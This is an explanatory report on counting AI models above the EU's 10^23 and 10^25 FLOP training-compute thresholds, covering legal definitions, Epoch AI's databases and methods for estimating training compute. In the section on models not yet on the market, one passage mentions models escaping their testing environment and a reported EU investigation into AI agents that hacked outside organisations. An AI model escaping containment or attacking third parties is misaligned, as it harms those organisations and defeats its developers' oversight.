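# Counting and projecting AI models above the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP training thresholds

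## What do the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds mean, and why count the models above them?

Some AI laws and guidelines apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The European Union has two such thresholds. The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) as a sign that a model is "general-purpose". Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used, so the number of models above either threshold has to be estimated. Most estimates start from public databases, chiefly the one kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Two detailed published forecasts project the count, one to 2028 and the other to 2030.

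### FLOP and training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". People often confuse FLOP, the total number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number a chip performs per second.

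A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. To train it, a developer runs text through it in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For the most common design, this takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training compute is the total FLOP used in training, so it rises with the size of the model and the amount of data.

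Training compute totals are large enough that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The EU's two thresholds are two orders of magnitude apart, so 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times 10^23. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is at fifty times the lower threshold and half the upper one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer adds up only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer adds up "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation,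 the training of the larger parent model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large training run and still stay under 10^25 FLOP.

### Why compute stands in for capability

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models may do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each step is a tendency, and compute is linked less closely to risk than to loss. In *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, EU legislators describe cumulative compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model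 capabilities". The European Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy".

Compute also has a practical advantage over capability tests, because a developer planning a large training run has to reserve the chips in advance and can work out the total compute before the run begins. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test.

The main objection to the thresholds is that capability no longer comes only from training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points to models that reason at length or sample many answers before settling on one, and to software that gives a model tools and a memory. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each question. The second model would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold. These figures are hypothetical,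 but the effect is real, and Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful as a first screen but not enough on their own. A threshold count is best read as a count of large training runs. It is only a rough guide to how capable the models are, and a rougher one now than when legislators chose the numbers.

### What each threshold does in law

The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but this definition includes nothing a developer can measure, so the Commission supplied an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP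 meets this test but is too narrow to be general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP may still qualify.

The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP by looking at how much compute developers typically use to train models with about a billion parameters, a size that a recital of the Act names as a mark of generality. Its evidence is eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Size and compute are only loosely related in this group. The model with the most parameters used the least compute and falls below the threshold, while the smallest, with 600 million parameters, exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation. It changed the figure after deciding that several models below 10^23 FLOP, which academic groups and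 non-profits had built purely for research, did not represent the models it meant to regulate.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, provide information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under open-source licences are exempt from some of these duties.

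The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

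A provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It must argue that the model is not among the most advanced, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Pointing to safeguards is not enough. The way the Act defines high-impact capabilities also matters for counting. It defines them by comparison with the most advanced models, a standard that rises every year, but identifies them by a compute threshold that stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

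The 10^25 threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's site still has 10^25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the amendment mainly responded to problems such as missing technical standards. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The 10^23 figure has less legal force because it comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

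Enforcement is now under way. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the duties began on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A third threshold, 10^26 FLOP, appears in American law and in both forecasts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use it to define the "frontier" models they regulate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third from Illinois. An earlier federal executive order, since revoked, set a reporting requirement at the same level.

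### What it costs to reach each threshold

The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s by the Commission's figures. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. Dividing the lower threshold by that speed gives

10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 70,000 hours.

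Reaching the lower threshold would take one chip eight years, or a thousand chips three days. The upper threshold takes a hundred times as much computation, about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. These figures depend somewhat on the assumed efficiency. The lower threshold takes about 56,000 chip-hours at 50% of peak and about 94,000 at 30%.

The costs in the table are based on a round rental price of $3 per chip-hour, but actual prices vary by provider and over time. Each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $70,000 to the cost of reaching 10^23 FLOP and $7 million to the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP.

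| Training compute | What the threshold does | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Indicative sign of a general-purpose model (EU guidelines) | about 70,000 | about $210,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk (EU AI Act) | about 7 million | about $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Marks out frontier models (California, New York) | about 70 million | about $210 million |

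Published estimates are similar. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate that 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. The European Commission, on a question-and-answer page, puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run in the tens of millions. All these figures cover only the chips for one successful run, not salaries, data or abandoned attempts.

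A start-up or a well-funded university group can afford to train a model above 10^23 FLOP. Training one above 10^25 FLOP takes the budget of a large company or a heavily financed laboratory, which is why far fewer developers have done it and why they are much easier to name.

### Who uses the counts

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the most direct use for these counts. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The number of requests it must send and replies its staff must read depends on how many models and providers are over each threshold. Providers' duty to notify the Commission starts only at 10^25, so the Commission has no automatic count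 of models between the two thresholds. Providers submit notifications above 10^25 through a confidential channel. When the Commission announced the 10^23 criterion in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported, citing Epoch AI, that at least 201 models were over the threshold and another 126 were possibly over it.

Developers have a narrower interest in the count, which can help them contest a systemic-risk classification. To do so, a developer must show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the guidelines direct the Commission to consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better argument if dozens of other models used far more compute than if its model is one of only five above the threshold.

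The counts also matter to those who must decide whether to move the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute of the largest training run has been growing about 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every eighteen months. When Rahman and colleagues wrote in early 2024, 10^25 FLOP was the frontier, and only a few models had reached it. By February 2025 xAI had released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore falls further behind the frontier each year and covers more ordinary models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. The better choice depends partly on how fast the count grows, which the forecasts try to estimate.

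Epoch AI gathers data from research papers, company announcements, benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news searches in more than a dozen languages. Its staff estimate training compute when the developer has not reported it. Epoch AI calls any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "large-scale". Its first published list of these models, in April 2024, had 81 entries, the earliest being two Go-playing systems that DeepMind announced in 2017. A separate table held 86 more models that might have passed the threshold, but their developers had released too little information to tell. The forecast to 2030 uses a different Epoch AI collection, of "notable" models. A model qualifies as notable if it is highly cited, costly to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

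## Which models are counted, and which would the law cover?

The number of models above a threshold depends on what counts as one model. A developer usually starts with a large pre-training run, in which the model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Rounds of post-training then teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or write code. A developer can make a dozen products with different names from a single pre-training run, and other companies may build more from it. Counting products therefore gives a much higher total than counting pre-training runs. The AI Act uses neither unit exactly, and it leaves out some models that a database would include.

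### What Epoch AI counts as one model

Epoch AI counts base models in its forecast to 2030, meaning models that come from a new training run. It does not separately count derived models, which are made by further training or modifying an existing model. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, so the two count as one. Epoch AI counts this way because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track, though it accepts that some matter in their own right.

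Epoch AI applies much the same rule to its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. Anyone can download and adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the adapted versions do not get their own entries. The rule is harder to apply when developers disclose little. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately but marks both entries as speculative. It thinks they probably build on a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is also on the list. If both build on GPT-4o itself, they are related to it as R1 is to V3, and a strict count of training runs would exclude them, giving 31 models.

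### Four overlapping sets of models

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) divides the organisation's database into overlapping sets. "All models" contains more than 3,700 entries, including systems that staff came across while studying other subjects, such as AI for biology. "Large-scale" models are those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, whatever they do. "Frontier" models were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. "Notable" models meet at least one of five criteria: 1,000 or more citations, large training cost, significant use, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance.

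Grok-3 belongs to all four sets, but many models belong to only one or two. The frontier set's threshold is relative, so it rises as developers train larger models. In mid-2025, ten models on Epoch AI's list had estimates of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP or more, so a new model just above 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded the EU's systemic-risk threshold but missed the frontier set. A much smaller model from years earlier can remain in the frontier set because Epoch AI compares each model only with those that existed at its release.

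A very expensive model qualifies as notable on the day its developer announces it, but a small one may need years to gather 1,000 citations or a large user base. So the number of notable models for a recent year keeps rising after the year is over. Epoch AI found evidence of this delay in its own database, where the number of notable models with known compute appears to fall after 2021. In a copy of the database that is a year older, the decline starts sooner, so at least part of the apparent fall is probably due to late entries.

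The forecast uses an even narrower group, which includes only notable models with a compute estimate. For 2023, Epoch AI had 70 notable base models but compute estimates for only 44 of them. These filters remove few models near the frontier and many more near 10^23 FLOP.

### When a derived model is legally a new one

In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and includes anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission would therefore count R1 and V3 as one model, as Epoch AI does. On its AI Act help pages, the Commission explains that providers constantly make small changes and often sell a more heavily altered version under a new name. It could not find a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't, so for now it treats every version a provider makes from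 the same pre-training run as one model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third as much compute as the original model. The Commission made this threshold proportional because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed FLOP threshold would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

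Epoch AI's forecast, published two months before the final guidelines, describes a broader version of this rule, in which any modification above one-third makes a distinct model. In the final guidelines, the rule applies only to outside companies, so the original developer can double a model's training compute and it still counts as one model.

A company that modifies someone else's model often won't know how much compute was used to train it. If the company can't reasonably find out or make an estimate, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A company that could rely on this estimate could use a third of that amount, about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, to modify the model before becoming a provider. That is 46 times as much as a company with no estimate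 could use.

A modified systemic-risk model that meets the one-third test is also presumed to pose systemic risk, even if the modification took less than 10^25 FLOP. The new provider has the full systemic-risk duties, but its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects few companies to meet the test now, but thinks the number may grow as companies put more compute into modifying models.

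### Models that are not on the EU market

Epoch AI counts any publicly known model that meets its other criteria, even before release. Its list of 33 models included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which Meta was still training at the time. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research, development or prototyping before release. An announced model that is never released would therefore stay in a database, but the Act would not cover it.

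However, the duty to notify starts earlier. A developer that plans to release a model in the EU is supposed to estimate the model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The Commission may therefore have notifications for models that developers later abandoned.

A model can also count as placed on the market without a public release. The Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, if a bank trained its own general-purpose model and used it to process loan applications from French customers, the Act would probably cover that model. Epoch AI would have no entry for it unless the bank disclosed its existence.

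It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment and causes harm outside the company. An EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises this question, because it concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act covers such cases, it would apply to some models before their developers release them.

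Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model as a free download or through a website can be enough. A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider. Epoch AI's list includes models whether or not anyone offers them in the EU, such as those from the Saudi oil company Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei.

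### Video generators and narrow models

Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Their developers have not disclosed the training compute. Epoch AI included them because they performed better than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had the chips for a larger training run.

Training compute alone doesn't determine whether a video generator is legally a general-purpose model. The European Commission included text-to-video in its indicative test because such models can produce a very wide range of scenes, though it acknowledges that they usually have narrower abilities than language models. A video generator above 10^25 FLOP would probably be presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider could argue that its capabilities fall well short of those of the most advanced models.

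Besides speech transcription, the Commission's examples of models too narrow to be general-purpose include systems that only play chess, forecast the weather, sharpen images or compose songs from a text prompt. Any of these trained with 10^24 FLOP would still be a large-scale model in Epoch AI's database. In *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects debate and litigation over which models are general enough.

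### Release dates and compute added later

The August 2027 deadline for models on the market before August 2025 can also apply to versions released now, because all of a provider's versions of a model count as the same model. The European Commission says that a new release may still be within the transition period, and that determining whether it is a new model may require unpublished details of its training. An outsider with only a list of model names and release dates therefore can't determine exactly which models already have to comply.

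Compute can also accumulate after release. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24 over the next year through post-training. The total is then 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the upper threshold. For this reason, the European Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout a model's life. A database estimate made at release could easily leave out the added compute.

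Developers can cross the threshold by merging models, even if no single training run exceeds it. Merging combines the parameters of two or more existing models, often by averaging them. The Commission adds together the compute used for all the original models. If a developer merged two models that it had trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model would have a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI would not count it as a new model above 10^25 FLOP, because neither training run was that large.

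The Commission also lets providers leave out some computation that contributes to the finished model. They need not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Two developers could use the same total computation and end up on different sides of 10^25 FLOP, depending on what they used it for.

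### Exceptions in both directions

The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The Commission says a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

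If a provider successfully contests the presumption for a model above the threshold, its extra duties stop, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission can also designate the same model later on other grounds.

These exceptions could greatly affect how many companies are involved. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement collected in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they based this on the Act's focus on models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

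The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, which is within that range. OpenAI developed eight of the models and Google six. But some of the twelve developers were far behind the frontier by mid-2025. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, was trained with about 2% as much compute as Grok-3. If companies in that position contested their classification and won, the number of providers would be closer to the bottom of the drafters' range.

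### One model family, three totals

An invented example shows how much the count depends on what is treated as a single model. A developer pre-trains a language model called Alder with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it in the EU, and then makes a chat version and a reasoning version. A medical software firm lightly adapts Alder for hospitals, and a programming-tools company trains it much further on computer code. All five versions are general-purpose models, and each exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the compute for the original Alder is included.

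| Version | Made by | Compute added (FLOP) | Count every version | Count new training runs | Count as the EU guidelines do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Original developer | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alder Chat | Original developer | 10^23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder Reason | Original developer | 8 × 10^24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder Med | Medical software firm | 10^22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder Code | Programming-tools company | 9 × 10^24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
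| **Total above 10^25 FLOP** | | | **5** | **1** | **2** |

Epoch AI counts one model, because only the original Alder came from a new pre-training run. The EU count is two, the original Alder and Alder Code. Alder Reason and Alder Code each used more than a third of the original Alder's compute, which is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but only Alder Code is legally a new model, because an outside company made it.

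The release date can also change which models have duties in force. Suppose the developer released Alder in June 2025, and both Alder Reason and Alder Code came out in the autumn of 2026. The developer would have until August 2027 to comply for all three of its versions, including Alder Reason. The programming-tools company would presumably have to comply immediately, because it became the provider of a new model after August 2025. In December 2026, Alder Code would then be the only member of the family with systemic-risk duties in force, but a count of new training runs leaves it out.

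### The official list

Article 52(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission web page, explains how to submit notifications but names no models. There are therefore no official entries to compare with Epoch AI's.

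When the list appears, it may not include compute figures, since the Act requires only a list of models. The Commission should already have those figures for models that providers have notified. Each notification must give the provider's compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider reached it.

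## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Some developers publish a model's training compute. For other models, researchers estimate it from public information, which may be the model's size and training data, the chips and training time, the cost, or only test scores. Epoch AI used all of these for its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. For eight of the 33, it had too little information to give a number.

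### Figures from the developer

The strongest evidence is a statement from the developer, because it has its own records of the training run. Inflection AI reported in *Inflection-2* (2023) that it had trained the model on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 FLOP. This is plausible, since 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about two months to do that much computation. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate "high-precision". But the company gave a round number, so the exact total could be slightly below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

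Some developers state a model's training compute only relative to another model's, so the result depends on the estimate for that other model. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of tests and so probably took at least as much compute.

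Developers may also count FLOP differently. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. According to *Estimation*, a guide to its database, Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they advertise speeds. A developer that counts it as one will report half as much compute for the same training run.

### Parameters and training data

If a developer discloses a language model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute:

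training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the six comes from. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the layers to find out how to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's inputs, and it uses the second result to repeat the process for the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the prediction, so together they add four FLOP per parameter, for a total of six. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

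Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, though it may have used the same formula.

Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts". Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula needs the active parameters:

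6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give an estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would put the model well above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when its training compute is a third of that.

The formula is a close approximation for most language models. It omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to each other, which grows with the passage's length. It also covers only the training stages whose tokens are counted. Leaving out the stages after pre-training makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because they took only about 4% of the total chip time. It can matter more for reasoning models. In estimating OpenAI's 2024 computing costs, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for reasoning models such as o1 took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training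 the base model.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations this way when it has the inputs. It did so for seven of the 33 models on its list, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and ByteDance's Doubao-pro.

### Chips and training time

An estimate can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines includes a hardware-based approach for providers. Providers can look up their own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess it.

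GPT-4 is the best-known example. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that OpenAI was keeping the model's design secret, so they had gathered details from many sources. A year later Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. They put the combined peak speed of these chips at 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the chips could have done

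6.28 × 10^18 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

if they had run at full speed throughout. Patel and Nishball's figure for GPT-4 is 2.15 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of about 42%.

Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. At 30% utilisation over 90 days, GPT-4's training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 50% over 100 days, it is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and utilisation would have to be below about 20% for the total to fall under it.

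That range holds only if the reports about the chips and the training time are right. Epoch AI's guide treats errors in such reports as the larger risk. It sorts estimates into three classes, each with a 90% interval: "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the inputs are second-hand. A factor of 31 either way would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That seems too wide for a model that has been reported on this much, and Epoch AI's list of 33 gives GPT-4 the milder label "low-precision".

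Good evidence on utilisation is scarce. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models in one analysis of its database. Examples in its older guide range from about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. In a more recent analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to teach models to reason. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because they spend much of their time generating answers. As developers do more of this training, an hour of chip time will produce fewer FLOP on average.

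The number format adds to the uncertainty. Chips can work faster if they store each number in fewer bits. An H100's peak speed, for example, is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Patel and Nishball reported that AI companies were reaching up to 40% of peak with 16-bit numbers and up to 35% with 8-bit numbers. At those rates, the same chips do about 75% more operations per hour with 8-bit numbers.

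The hardware method can be tested on DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek published the chip time as well as the model's size and data. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The table shows what an outsider would have estimated from the chip time alone.

| Assumed number format | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
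|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The estimate from parameters and data is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training, so an outsider who knew this would probably have used the bottom row and got an estimate about two or three times too high, because the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 35% of their 16-bit peak. An outsider who didn't know this and assumed the more common 16-bit format would have come closer.

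### Training cost

Sometimes the only clue is how much a developer spent. Dividing the cost by the rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for hardware:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the known cost of training and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 7.7 million H100-hours, which would cost $23 million at $3 an hour.

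An estimate based on training cost is less certain than one based on hardware because the price of computing is also unknown. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. In its estimate of OpenAI's costs, Epoch AI allowed for prices between $1.50 and $3 per H100-hour. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $40 million, that would pay for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at $3 an hour, with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. At $1.50 an hour, with 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, it would pay for 6.6 × 10^25, almost five times as much. The range is wider still because the exact cost is unknown. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

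Estimating compute from cost also requires knowing what the cost includes. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 is its 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. If another company quoted a cost that included them, an estimate based on that cost would overstate the compute used in the final training run.

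### Benchmark scores

When a developer discloses nothing about the training, researchers can still test the model. Models trained with more compute tend to get higher scores, so a score is a clue to the compute. Inferring one from the other is called benchmark imputation. Epoch AI does it in three steps:

1. It collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It does this both for models with known training compute and for the models it wants to estimate.
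2. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the known models' scores and training compute. The curve is S-shaped because weak models all score near the bottom, strong ones all score near the top, and most of the change happens in between.
3. For each model with unknown compute, it finds the point on each curve that matches the model's score. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

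A simple sigmoid has the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Turning it round gives the compute for a known score:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Suppose a benchmark has an m of 24.5 and a k of 1.5 (both invented). A model that scores 80% has an x of 25.42, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If two other benchmarks gave 1.4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, the median would still be 2.7 × 10^25, so one outlier has little effect on the estimate. But the method is unreliable near the top of the curve. On this benchmark, a score of 95% gives 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and a score of 97% gives 6.6 × 10^26, so two percentage points more than double the estimate.

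The estimates also depend on which known models the curve is fitted to. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so an older model usually needed more compute to reach a given score. A curve fitted to older models would give estimates that are too high for newer ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI used only known models that were at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning that they scored at least as well as Llama 3 models would be expected to with the same compute. It expected the models it was estimating, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than Llama 3.

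Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It hid the known compute of one model, fitted the curves to the others and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure, then repeated this for other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient mixture-of-experts model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Some errors put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

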